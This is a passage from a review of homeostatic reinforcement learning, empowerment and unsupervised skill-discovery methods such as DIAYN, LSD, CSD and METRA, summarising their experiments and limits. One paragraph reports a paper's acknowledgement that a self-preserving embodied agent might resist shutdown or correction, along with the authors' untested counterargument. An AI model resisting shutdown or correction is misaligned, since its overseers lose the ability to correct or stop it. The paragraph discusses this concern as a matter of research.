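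The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. Only coupled Possessors kept both agents alive for long, and observing the Partner's need made no difference without coupling. Coupled Possessors that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could see it passed more food when the Partner was hungry.

The Partner's death also ended the Possessor's episode, but an uncoupled Possessor still didn't share. A Possessor that always eats stays at its preferred level and earns zero reward per step, so it loses nothing when the episode ends. A reward for being alive might have given it a selfish reason to feed the Partner, but Yoshida and Man did not test one.

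In a second environment, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to reach the Partner. In one version it couldn't access the Partner's energy directly. The Partner showed an "expression" of five numbers that depended on its energy, and the Possessor learned to read such expressions by practising on its own. The two agents lasted for:

| Possessor | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
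|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner | 342–356 steps | 295–368 steps |
| Coupled to the Partner | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 steps | 1,125–1,182 steps |

*Averages over 20 runs. Ranges cover two ways of presenting the expression to the Possessor.*

An agent in this environment loses 0.003 units of energy per step and the episode ends when its energy reaches −1, so a Partner that starts at its set point of 0 and never eats lasts 333 steps. Possessors without coupling therefore did about as well as if they had ignored the Partner. Results for Possessors with untrained readers vary a lot between runs, and Yoshida and Man can't fully explain why these agents shared at all. Even a random reading of the expression may change with the Partner's hunger, in which case feeding the Partner would affect the Possessor's drive.

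Yoshida and Man gave the Possessors a motive to help by putting the Partner's welfare into their objective. The abstract describes the result as the emergence of prosocial behaviour, but the Possessors learned only when and how to help. The experiment is good evidence that a self-regulating agent doesn't become helpful merely because it can see that another agent is in need.

### Does empowerment prepare an agent for future needs?

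In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues treat homeostasis as the agent's basic goal and empowerment as a means to it. An agent with a body can suffer damage to its sensors, limbs or even its decision-making, and some damage is irreversible. Because the agent can't predict every threat, they argue that the best general preparation is to keep a wide range of outcomes under its control for as long as possible. This should lead it to learn how the world works and to look after other agents, since they can widen or narrow its options.

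The definition of empowerment implies that an agent seeking it has a reason to avoid dying. The further claim that agents with more empowerment stay healthy for longer is plausible but untested. Ji and colleagues' theorem about adapting to later rewards gives this claim some support, but it applies when those rewards favour no direction in advance. An agent with a body already knows that it will need food, so it might do better to stay near the food than to go where it has the most options.

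The claim about learning also lacks a direct test. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite homeostatic agents that did better when their internal state influenced which policy they used, but those agents did not maximise empowerment. A direct test would give agents the same bodily needs, reward only some of them for empowerment, and then change the world in a way none of them had encountered. The paper lists many ways to build such a world, including sensors that blur when energy is low and joints that wear out, but it reports no experiments of its own.

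The evidence for care is weaker than Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest. They treat an experiment by Yoshida and Man as their most direct support, but its agents helped only when the designers coupled their drives. In the open-field version, where both agents could move, each also had a selfish reason to keep the other alive, because at every step it had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Agents without coupling still didn't learn to help. This result isn't decisive, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the agents looked only about 100 steps ahead, and the chance of an accident in that time was about 5%. An agent that planned further ahead, or that maximised empowerment, might have behaved differently. Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite the maximum occupancy agent that let its pet roam, but that agent valued the pet's unpredictability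 rather than its welfare.

They acknowledge that an agent built to preserve itself might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. No experiment in the paper addresses either claim.

### Who chooses the set points?

Keramati and Gutkin attribute an animal's set points and the shape of its drive to evolution. The designer of an artificial agent has to choose them, so the objection to prior preferences applies here too. Keramati and Gutkin also note that one can interpret drive as surprise, $-\ln p(H)$.

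The designer also chooses how much each need matters, sometimes unintentionally. Laurencon and colleagues criticise an earlier model for giving the agent explicit priorities, and let their own agent work them out. But the straight-line distance gives one unit of each resource equal weight, so the priorities depend on the units the designer picks. If an agent lacks one litre of water and one kilogram of food, the two needs contribute equally to the distance. If the designer measures water in millilitres instead, the water deficit becomes 1,000 and the agent will almost ignore its hunger.

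The designer also has to decide how the agent measures what it has consumed. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate the value of food and water from taste, before digestion. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to operate a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. The same assumption would explain the appeal of saccharine, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An agent that estimates its reward this way will also seek things whose value it overestimates.

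These choices still require less of the designer than a task reward does. A set point for battery charge doesn't specify where to go, when to leave or how to move, and the same set point can be used in a different building. Set points for robots are often easy to justify, because the manufacturer knows which temperatures and charge levels the hardware can withstand.

### Does a satisfied agent simply rest?

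In Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 model, simulated thirsty agents pressed the key until they reached the set point and then stopped. Their internal state didn't change while they did nothing, so they had no reason to start again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) removed this resting point by letting the body change even when the agent is idle, so the agent constantly has to regulate itself.

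This gets the agent moving again, but not necessarily often. Suppose the agent in the meal example loses 0.1 units per step. Its average drive is lowest if it eats whenever its level falls to 9, which raises the level to 11, so it needs one meal every 20 steps. As long as it gets back to the food in time, its reward is the same whether it sleeps or wanders between meals. If it lives beside an unlimited supply, it may never go anywhere.

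Putting a second resource elsewhere forces the agent to travel, but it can settle into a routine once it knows the way. In the 2024 simulation, the agent's movements became concentrated on the line between the two resources as it learned. This routine is a sensible way to stay alive, but it is close to the short repeated cycle that counts as standstill.

Yoshida and colleagues therefore regard homeostatic and intrinsic rewards as complementary. A satisfied agent could use its free time to explore, and what it found might help it later. The squared drive would also determine when the agent stops exploring. At level $h$, a meal of 2 units gives a reward of $4(9-h)$. If exploring gives a steady reward of 3 per step, an agent that compares only immediate rewards will explore while its level is above 8.25 and eat when it falls below. It would need to stop exploring sooner if the food were far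 away. Yoshida and colleagues also describe 2023 work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. This helped the agent explore and adapt in a changing world, and it could make behaviour more varied without a separate exploration reward.

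## Why do agents that teach themselves skills often settle for static poses?

An agent that has met its needs could spend its free time on skill discovery, practising behaviours that an observer can tell apart. But two motionless poses can be as easy to tell apart as two runs in opposite directions, and poses are much easier to learn. Since 2022, the main remedy has been a constraint that makes a skill's reward depend on how far it takes the agent. Agents trained this way learn to run, and some learn to open cupboards, but which skills they learn depends on how the designer measures distance.

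### Rewarding an agent for being recognisable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, proposed the best-known method, DIAYN. It repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent draws a skill $z$ at random, with equal probability for each, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. It acts according to a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ that takes the skill as an input.
3. A second network, the discriminator $q(z\mid s)$, guesses the skill from each state and learns from its mistakes.
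4. The agent receives the reward $r=\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)$.

With two skills, the agent receives a reward of 1 bit in a state where the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct skill, 0.85 bits where it assigns 0.9, and 0 bits where it assigns 0.5.

The quantity behind this reward is the mutual information between skills and states,

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S).$$

Drawing the skills evenly keeps $H(Z)$ at its maximum. The other term depends on the true probability of each skill given the state, which is too expensive to calculate, so the discriminator's guess takes its place. A guess can't do better on average than the true probabilities, which gives a lower bound:

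$$I(S;Z)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)\big].$$

Training the discriminator brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the policy raises it.

This is the formula given earlier for estimating empowerment, with the skill in place of the action. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore interpret DIAYN as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a skill lets the agent react along the way. The reward is also based on effective rather than potential empowerment, so options the agent doesn't use add nothing to it.

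Measuring empowerment strictly would also require adjusting how often the agent uses each skill. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, did this, and its agents soon practised only a handful of skills. They chose the more distinctive skills more often, so the others had little chance to improve. DIAYN avoids this by choosing every skill with equal probability.

### Two poses and two runs

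Suppose a four-legged robot is learning two skills. It could bend one knee about 2 degrees forwards for one and 2 degrees backwards for the other, or run ten metres east for one and ten metres west for the other. If the discriminator can tell the knee angles apart, either pair earns 1 bit per step, the most that two skills can earn. The robot can learn the knee bends almost immediately. To run, it first has to learn a gait, and if it falls over, it may look much the same under both skills. Once it has mastered the knee bends, learning to run would bring no extra reward.

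Adding skills doesn't force the robot to move. With eight joints and two recognisable settings for each, it has $2^8=256$ poses, enough for 8 bits of mutual information between skills and states without taking a step. This is possible because mutual information doesn't depend on scale. For states $S$ and skills $Z$, $I(f(S);Z)=I(S;Z)$ for any reversible change $f$, such as shrinking every distance a hundredfold.

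Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that slight differences are enough to tell skills apart, so they rewarded each skill for acting as randomly as possible by adding $H(A\mid S,Z)$ to the objective with a weight of 0.1. If random jitter moves the knee by 5 degrees either way, the discriminator will confuse poses that are 4 degrees apart. But it can still distinguish poses 30 degrees apart, so the entropy term only separates the skills by about as much as the jitter.

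The remedy works better in a grid world, where the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills and each skill moves around its own share. On the nine-cell grid, three skills would get three cells each. Without the entropy term, a skill that stood still in one of its cells would earn the same 1.58 bits as one that moved among all three.

In the 2018 experiments, DIAYN did produce movement. A simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and to flip, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line. Later researchers got much less movement. When Park, Choi and colleagues trained DIAYN on the ant for *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), the ant learned only to take up postures. On both the ant and the half-cheetah, agents trained with DIAYN ended their episodes closer to their starting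 state than an agent that acted at random. The same was true of DADS, a related method that learns to predict the next state from the skill.

The ant comparison was a little unfair to DIAYN, because it tested the method with a continuous range of skills. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) points out that DIAYN's inventors had used a list of separate skills and reported that continuous ones worked less well. But a 2023 comparison with 16 separate skills also found only poses. Training time may explain some of the disagreement. In a hurdle-jumping task, the skills from DIAYN and DADS became less useful as training continued from 500,000 to 2 million episodes. This suggests that the agents moved around early in training and later stopped, because the discriminator recognises a still pose more reliably than movement.

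Designers can get more movement out of DIAYN by showing the discriminator only the robot's position. The robot then gets no reward for poses, but it also gets none for flips and turns, and the designers have to know in advance that position is the feature that matters.

### A map that cannot stretch

Park, Choi and colleagues instead changed the objective. Their agent learns a map $\phi$ that turns each state into a point, and a skill $z$ is a direction on this map. If the discriminator is a bell curve centred on the agent's displacement between the first and last states, its score, leaving out a constant, is

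$$\big(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\big)^{\top}z\;-\;\tfrac12\,\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|^2 .$$

The first term is large when the agent moves a long way in the skill's direction, while the second penalises long displacements. They kept only the first term. On its own, however, it would let the map enlarge itself without limit until a slight knee bend covered any distance at all. They therefore required that

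$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of states, so that two states can't be further apart on the map than they are in the agent's sensor readings. Mathematicians call such a map 1-Lipschitz, which gives the method its name, Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD).

Suppose the robot has two skills, $z=+1$ and $z=-1$. With angles in radians and positions in metres, the knee bends move it 0.03 from its starting state and the runs move it 10.

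| Score | Knee bends | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in bits | 1 | 1 |
| Both terms, any map | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First term only, any map | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| First term only, map that can't stretch | 0.03 | 10 |

*Highest possible score for each pair of skills.*

Dropping the penalty makes distance valuable, and the constraint ensures that the agent has to cover the distance in the world.

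At each step the agent receives a reward of $(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^{\top}z$, and these rewards add up to the total displacement along the skill's direction $z$. A leg that swings forwards and back contributes nothing overall, so the map learned for the ant mostly recorded the ant's position and hardly depended on its leg joints. Random static on a screen would also earn nothing on average, because it moves against the skill's direction as often as along it.

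The codes for separate skills have to average to zero, or an agent can gain reward without making the skills differ. If it runs to the same spot ten metres away under both skills, the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can earn it 10 for one and 0 for the other, an average of 5. With $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, it would earn 10 and −10, an average of 0.

### How far the constrained agents went

Park, Choi and colleagues trained each method eight times and counted how many squares of floor the agent touched in 200 episodes. On the ant and a simulated humanoid, LSD covered more ground than the competing methods, including versions given hints about position. With 16 separate skills, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, two flips and three poses. Without the constraint, the ant covered far less ground. Adding the constraint to DIAYN didn't help, because DIAYN has no reward for going further.

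They also tested whether the skills were useful for tasks. A second network chose a new skill every 25 steps for the ant or every 125 for the humanoid, and was rewarded for reaching places on the floor. LSD got the most reward in all four of these tasks.

An LSD agent can also head for a goal without further training, by choosing the skill that points from its current position on the map to the goal's. In a simple test, a dot could move up to one unit per step along each axis. It had practised in episodes of only ten steps, and now had 100 steps to reach a goal:

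| Method | Goals within 10 units | Within 20 | Within 40 | Within 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DIAYN, policy can't see its position | 100% | 80% | 35% | 15% |
| DIAYN, random starting points | 41% | 20% | 12% | 5% |

*Share of goals reached, averaged over eight runs. Distances are along each axis.*

The agent in this test is a dot and can't hold a pose, so the test provides little evidence about static skills. It does show another benefit of treating skills as directions, because the skills still work outside the area where the agent practised.

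### Making easy movements count for less

LSD's distance treats all sensor readings alike. Suppose a robot arm sweeps its gripper half a metre across a table. Also pushing a puck 20 centimetres is much harder, but it raises the distance only from 0.50 to 0.54 metres and so increases the reward by only 8%. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that agents trained with LSD learned to wave the arm but not to move the puck. The 2022 experiments had avoided this problem by directing the agent's attention to the object.

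Their own method, CSD, keeps LSD's reward but measures a step by how unusual it is for the agent at present:

$$d(s,s')=(s'-\mu(s))^{\top}\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,(s'-\mu(s)).$$

A model trained on the agent's recent behaviour predicts the average next state $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ around it, and the distance is scaled by that spread. If the gripper typically moves 5 centimetres in a step, moving it 5 centimetres counts as 1. If the puck typically moves 0.2 centimetres, because the arm rarely touches it, moving it 1 centimetre counts as 25. Once the agent regularly pushes the puck a centimetre, the same push counts as only 1, so the agent has more to gain from learning another skill.

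In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, agents trained with CSD could do 10 on average without receiving a task reward. DIAYN agents could do four, LSD agents two and DADS agents none. Early in training, CSD's distance was large for sliding a cabinet door. That distance fell as the agent learned to open the door, and the agent moved on to lifting a kettle and opening a microwave. In three tests with a robot arm and an object, only the CSD agents learned to move the object without help. Rescaling LSD's sensor readings did not produce the same result.

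LSD was designed to improve on DIAYN but scored lower in the kitchen environment, so maximising the wrong distance can evidently be worse than ignoring distance.

### Measuring distance in steps

Both methods still depend on sensor readings in which distance means something. In a camera image, a change of lighting can alter every pixel, while a step forward may alter few. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore measured temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This doesn't depend on what the agent's sensors look like. The constraint becomes

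$$\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le 1$$

for any two states one step apart. States 50 steps apart can then be at most 50 apart on the map, because each step on the way adds no more than 1.

Under METRA, two skills that start in the centre of the nine-cell grid can each earn 2 by going to opposite corners. Under DIAYN's discriminator reward, any two cells would be equally good, including neighbours. But once the METRA agent reaches its corner, it has no reason to leave, because it loses 1 for every step back. Each skill therefore ends with the agent standing still, although together the skills reach the far ends of the grid. This doesn't show up in the ant experiments, because the ant runs on open ground.

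Park, Rybkin and Levine derived the reward from a variant of mutual information based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. Work here means the amount of probability times the distance it moves. To make the two running skills indistinguishable, half the probability under each would have to move 20 metres, so the work is 10. For the knee bends, it is 0.03. The researchers also showed that LSD maximises an approximation of the same quantity with a different distance.

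The METRA paper compared its method with 11 earlier ones in five environments, with eight runs for most comparisons. METRA covered the most ground in most environments and was the only method that learned to walk from camera images, both as a four-legged robot and as a humanoid. The floor was coloured so that the images showed the agent's position. A network that combined METRA's skills did best or nearly best on five tasks.

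Agents trained only to seek novelty mostly moved chaotically. The simulated ant can combine its joint angles in endless ways, so these agents kept finding new poses without fully exploring the floor. METRA maps states to only a few dimensions, and its reward favors using them for the differences between states that take the most steps to cross. For the ant and the humanoid, a two-dimensional map learned to represent their position on the floor.

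### Does the constraint explain the success?

METRA's code enforces a looser constraint than its paper states. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the code uses a single penalty weight for all pairs of neighbouring states, so it limits only the average squared distance between them. When they trained METRA on the ant for 20 million steps, the average was 0.99, but some individual distances exceeded the limit. A skill's reward therefore doesn't strictly guarantee that the agent has travelled as far as the map indicates.

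They argue that METRA is better understood as a form of mutual information learning. METRA trains its map in a way that approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. When they trained the map on that bound directly, METRA's coverage on the ant stayed the same. Their simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains the map this way and keeps METRA's reward. In ten runs per task, CSF matched the best earlier methods' coverage in four of six environments, did much better than METRA in a robot-arm environment and worse on the four-legged robot with camera images.

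This doesn't vindicate DIAYN's objective. The full bound has a second part that approximately penalises long steps on the map, much like the term that LSD dropped. CSF uses this part to train the map but leaves it out of the agent's reward. When Zheng and colleagues put it back into the reward, the ant failed to discover skills. Mutual information can teach the agent to recognise directions, but the agent also needs a reward for going further in them. The map still needs a strict constraint, an average constraint or a penalty during training to keep it from inflating.

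The result also depends heavily on the form of the reward. CSF failed badly with other standard ways of comparing skills and states, so it would go too far to claim that mutual information is enough in general. Eysenbach, DIAYN's first author, also co-wrote this paper.

### Is further better?

All these methods use distance in the chosen measure as a proxy for usefulness. For LSD, even the units can matter. If the designer measures position in kilometres, a ten-metre run counts as 0.01 while the knee bend still counts as 0.03, so the agent scores higher by posing. Park, Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each reading according to how much it varied under random behaviour, but they acknowledge that the shape of the state space still affects which skills emerge.

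Temporal distance doesn't depend on units, but it undervalues actions that are quick and irreversible. The map has to use the shorter of the two distances between states, one for each direction. Knocking over and breaking a vase takes one step, so the broken and unbroken states count as only one step apart, even though the vase can never be restored. Park, Rybkin and Levine suggest a map with a separate distance for each direction, but they left this for future work.

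Repetitive movement is also a problem. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), which teaches skills from recorded motions, tried to build on METRA, but the reward collapsed to zero. An agent that senses only its own body returns to the same sensed state after each cycle of a walk, so its displacement is zero however well it walks. The paper used DIAYN instead, while noting that DIAYN can produce skills that differ only minimally.

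Slow movement earns too little as well. If a skill's code has length 0.3, METRA pays 0.30 for a full step of length 1 and only 0.09 for a step of length 0.3, so the agent always does best at full speed. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* adds a second reward,

$$r=\frac{1}{1+\sigma\,\|(\phi(s')-\phi(s))-z\|^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how strict the match must be. This reward is highest when the step matches the code in length as well as direction. With $\sigma=1$, the short step now earns 1 and the full step 0.67. A code of length zero would even ask the agent to stand still, which is a useful skill for a robot as long as it isn't the only one.

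The experiments are partly circular, because most of them count the squares of floor an agent visits or set tasks that involve reaching a place, and an agent rewarded for travelling far should do well on both. Tasks that require something other than travelling provide better evidence. LSD beat DIAYN and DADS when the ant had to rotate to a given angle, and CSD's kitchen skills included opening doors and lifting a kettle.

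Recent work has mostly refined these methods. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) describes METRA as reliable in high-dimensional spaces and uses it as a baseline. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on distance-maximising methods and adds knowledge of the body's symmetry.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills while it pursues a task, using the experience its choices in that task produce. METRA and CSF learn their skills before using them, so the designer has to guess which distance will matter. Wayfarer reduces the need to guess, but it requires a task reward.

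## What do priors from people and bodies add to self-taught skills?

An agent that covers a lot of ground may do it by rolling over, ramming things or flailing its limbs. Designers can rule out much of this behavior using knowledge of the robot's body, recordings of people moving, or judgements about which states are good. In recent experiments, these priors made skills safer and easier to use, but they also shaped much of the movement, so the new skills were mostly variations on what the designers had put in. A prior that is too strict can also make the robot stop moving again.

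### Why covering ground isn't enough

METRA, which measures distance in steps, gives the same reward for a full step along the skill's direction whether the robot runs or rolls. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained it on a simulated two-legged cheetah, using only camera images as input. The cheetah covered a lot of ground but flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. A real robot wouldn't survive that for long, and the reward doesn't account for damage.

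Extra joints make it harder for an agent to teach itself recognisable movements. If each motor could only push one way, push the other way or relax, the simulated ant, with eight motors, would have 6,561 combinations to choose from at each moment, and a humanoid with 69 would have about $10^{33}$. Very few of these would be part of anything a person would recognise as walking. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports that a humanoid trained with METRA moved its arms, legs, torso and head independently and arbitrarily.

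### Giving each part of the robot its own skills

*Divide, Discover, Deploy*, from August 2025, builds knowledge of the body into training for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The method has five parts:

1. The designers split the robot's state into factors, such as position, turning speed, height and tilt.
2. Each factor gets its own skill code and its own discovery objective. METRA suits position, because a robot can always travel further. DIAYN, which rewards skills for being recognisable, suits turning speed and tilt, which have natural limits.
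3. An extra "style" factor rewards a neutral stance, with the body level, 0.55 metres up and nearly still.
4. Fixed penalties discourage strained motors, joints at their limits and landing upside down, whatever the skill.
5. Training adds mirror images of every recorded step.

The reward is

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i r_i+\lambda_{N+1}r_{\text{style}}+r_{\text{penalty}},$$

where $r_i$ is the discovery reward for factor $i$. The weights $\lambda$ vary at random during training, with their squares adding up to 1, and the policy receives them as an input. If style has a weight of 0.8, for example, position can have at most 0.6. An operator can later turn style up to make the robot cautious, or down to let it move more freely. The penalties have no such dial.

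The mirrored copies rely on the robot's left-right and front-back symmetry. If the robot walks forwards and to the left under one code, the mirrored copy shows it walking forwards and to the right under the reflected code. For DIAYN factors, the codes swap entries instead. These changes to the codes have to combine in the same way as the body's reflections. Otherwise, one movement could get two different codes, and the networks would receive contradictory training examples.

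The agent also gets new skill codes several times per episode. With one code per episode, the robots tended to keep performing their first skill and ignore later commands. The researchers suspect that an agent could infer its skill from its own state, and so stayed in whatever configuration was already earning reward. Changing the code partway through makes this familiar kind of standstill unrewarding.

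### What the style reward and the symmetry changed

The researchers trained five agents with the style factor and five without it, using METRA for position and DIAYN for turning speed:

| Measure | Without style | With style |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with body touching something | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Steps with a shank touching something | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| Steps with a thigh touching something | 4.04% | 0.03% |
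| Match between code and behaviour, position | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Match between code and behaviour, turning | 0.56 | 0.72 |

*Averages. A perfect match scores 1.*

The drop in contacts is expected, because the style reward penalises them directly. The better match between codes and behaviour is more interesting, because the style reward has no term for distinguishable skills. Starting from a safe stance therefore seems to have made the skills easier to learn.

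A second comparison varied only the discovery objectives and kept the style reward and the penalties throughout. Another network then learned to reach points up to 15 metres away on rough ground within 30 seconds by combining the finished skills.

| Discovery objective | Diversity of position | Diversity of turning | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, factors combined | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
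| METRA, factors combined | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| DIAYN for each factor | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA for each factor | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |
| Hand-tuned walking controller | – | – | 87% |

*Diversity is the spread of average states across more than 10,000 sampled skills.*

The mixture is the only version that does reasonably well in both respects, which the navigation task requires, though it is not the most diverse in either. The mixture's success rate has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so its difference from the hand-tuned controller means little, but its difference from the other skill sets is harder to dismiss.

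Symmetry didn't speed up learning or raise any score, and it often lowered the scores of METRA factors. But robots trained with it turned equally well in both directions, while those trained without it often favoured one side. When the researchers added a factor for the position of each foot, symmetry suppressed the lifting of individual feet. Without symmetry, the robot learned to lift one foot but never the others.

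The finished policy ran on a real ANYmal-D without further training. By setting the codes by hand, an operator made the robot walk, crouch, turn and tilt, and combine these movements, such as pitching while walking. The demonstration is encouraging but includes no counts of falls, contacts or failed commands, so all the safety figures come from simulation.

Knowledge of the robot's own body also didn't help it deal with other objects. When the researchers added a 10-kilogram box, the robot seldom learned to walk over to it, and when it did learn to push the box, it did so by colliding with it forcefully. Among obstacles, the robot moved throughout the space but didn't learn to avoid them.

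These skills may not be entirely self-taught, since the designers wrote seven style reward terms and eight penalty terms by hand and also chose the factors, objectives and reflections. Many task rewards have fewer terms. However, the designers wrote these terms once for a whole repertoire, and none of them describes walking or turning. The style comparison removes all seven style terms at once and appears to leave the penalties on in both groups, so it can't show how much each term contributes.

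### Starting from recorded movement

Recordings of movement are a much richer prior than a neutral stance. An early example, *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (Li, Blaes and colleagues, 2022), used recordings of Solo 8, a small simulated four-legged robot, performing six movements, including trotting, leaping and crawling. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of eight time steps and mixed them without labels. One network learned to tell the clips from the agent's own movements, and the agent earned a reward when its movements passed for clips. As in DIAYN, the agent also earned a reward for making its skill easy for a second network to recognise.

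Each reward makes up for a weakness in the other. An agent rewarded only for imitation could trot under every code. With six equally likely codes, making the skills recognisable raises the reward by up to $\ln 6=1.79$ nats, so the agent has a reason to use the other movements. Because imitation rules out odd poses, the skills are more likely to differ in gait than in the angle of one knee. The policy also ran on the real robot.

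*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, from October 2025, applies recordings to a far more complicated body, a simulated humanoid with 23 joints and 69 action dimensions. It uses 20 motion-capture clips of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. The method defines what counts as a skill before the agent starts moving, rather than learning this while the agent explores.

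An encoder learns to turn each state into a direction in a 16-dimensional space. Frames from the same clip should point the same way and frames from different clips should point apart. If $u$ and $v$ are the directions of two frames from one clip, and $n_j$ are those of frames from other clips, the encoder minimises

$$-\ln\frac{e^{u\cdot v/T}}{e^{u\cdot v/T}+\sum_j e^{u\cdot n_j/T}},$$

where $T$ sets how sharply it separates them. With $T=1$ and one frame from another clip, the loss is 0.69 when the encoder can't tell the clips apart. It falls to 0.13 when $u$ and $v$ coincide and $n$ points the opposite way. After training, the frames of each clip lined up almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.99998 out of 1.

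The agent then trains on a mixture of two kinds of episode:

1. In 70% of episodes it imitates. It starts from a frame of some clip, its skill code is that clip's direction, and its reward rises as the direction of its own state approaches the code. The episode ends if its body strays too far from the clip.
2. In the other 30% it discovers. It still starts from a frame of a clip, but the code is a random direction. The reward has the same form, and it uses a copy of the encoder that can keep learning but pays a penalty for drifting from the original.

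One policy handles both, so what it learns about staying upright and moving smoothly carries over from imitation to discovery.

Because every frame of a clip is made to point the same way, the direction alone hardly distinguishes a person running from a person frozen in one frame of a run. The encoder sees five frames at a time and a clock, which could help it tell them apart, but it never trains on frozen poses. The rule that ends an episode when the body leaves the clip is therefore probably much of the reason the agent keeps moving.

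### How new are the new skills?

On the running clips, the agent's body parts were on average 7.7 centimetres from their recorded positions. CALM and Meta-Motivo, two methods designed purely for imitation, were off by about 15 centimetres. Meta-Motivo's movements were more natural overall, according to a measure that compares their statistics with those of the recordings. DIAYN and METRA, which had no recordings to learn from, produced nothing resembling the clips.

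The researchers sampled codes near those of the clips to produce new movements. The humanoid sidestepped while turning by various amounts and punched at targets that no clip contained. The text describes the turning sidesteps as coming from a single clip of a step to the right, but the paper's own list also includes a step to the left, so the only new thing about the sidesteps is the turning.

The best evidence that these variations are useful comes from a test in which the humanoid had to reach a goal in a given style. The clips of sidestepping and backward movement contain no turns, so the agent needed movements from outside the data. The grounded agent took long detours to reach goals in front of it while still moving backwards. CALM ended up ignoring the style and running forwards, and Meta-Motivo moved backwards only when the goal was behind it. In the version without a style requirement,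 a fourth agent, ASE, often stood still because its reward stayed positive wherever it was.

The test suits the grounded method because it was the only one of these methods to practise with codes in between the clips. Its advantage on the test is also a reasonable argument for practising with such codes.

It is less clear how far the agent can depart from its recordings. The researchers mostly score new skills by how closely they resemble the clips, so a truly unfamiliar movement scores badly. They cite paths that cluster tightly around the originals as evidence of success, and they leave blends such as punching while walking to future work. The method finds new turns, targets and directions for movements people had already supplied, but there is little sign yet that it finds new kinds of movement.

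The comparisons also don't show which ingredient is responsible, because plain DIAYN, the version without recordings, lacks the pretrained encoder, the imitation episodes and the starting frames all at once. An obvious comparison would be an agent that started from the clips' frames but had no pretrained encoder. Another would be an agent that imitated in every episode, which would show what the discovery episodes add.

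### Asking people or language models what is good

A prior can also judge states instead of demonstrating movements. The usual way to include it is to multiply METRA's reward by a score:

$$r=w(s')\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z.$$

Here $\phi$ is METRA's map of states, $z$ is the skill's direction and $w$ is the score. The agent is still rewarded for travelling far, but the reward is larger in states the prior scores highly.

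Yang and colleagues obtained the score from existing AI models. When the robot's state was a list of numbers, they asked ChatGPT or Claude to write a short function, such as one that checks whether the cheetah has tipped more than 90 degrees. When the agent received only images, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a description. A state scored 1 if its image fit "stands normally" better than "flips over". Otherwise it scored a lower value $\alpha$, usually zero.

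This comparison, with three training runs for each agent, separates the effects of the prior and the discovery reward unusually clearly. Agents trained with the discovery reward alone, METRA, flipped most of the time. Agents trained with the prior alone, a score from CLIP, learned static postures. Agents trained with both ran with few flips and covered about as much ground as those trained with METRA alone. In this case, the movement came from the discovery reward and the posture from the prior.

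The comparison is imperfect because the agent without a discovery reward received a graded score instead of the all-or-nothing one. Graded scores also worked badly when Yang and colleagues used them to weight METRA's reward, so the graded score may explain part of that agent's failure.

Models such as CLIP help most when a preference is easy to describe in words but hard to write as a formula. Yang and colleagues asked for a "twisted" humanoid, and ten people who watched the videos picked the resulting agent over METRA's as the more twisted 90% of the time. Keeping out of a marked area is easy to define, and for that task a hand-written score did better than CLIP.

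Jerky movement is hard to detect by scoring single states, because each frame may look fine. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) instead applies human preferences to a skill's whole trajectory and optimises for them together with the discovery objective.

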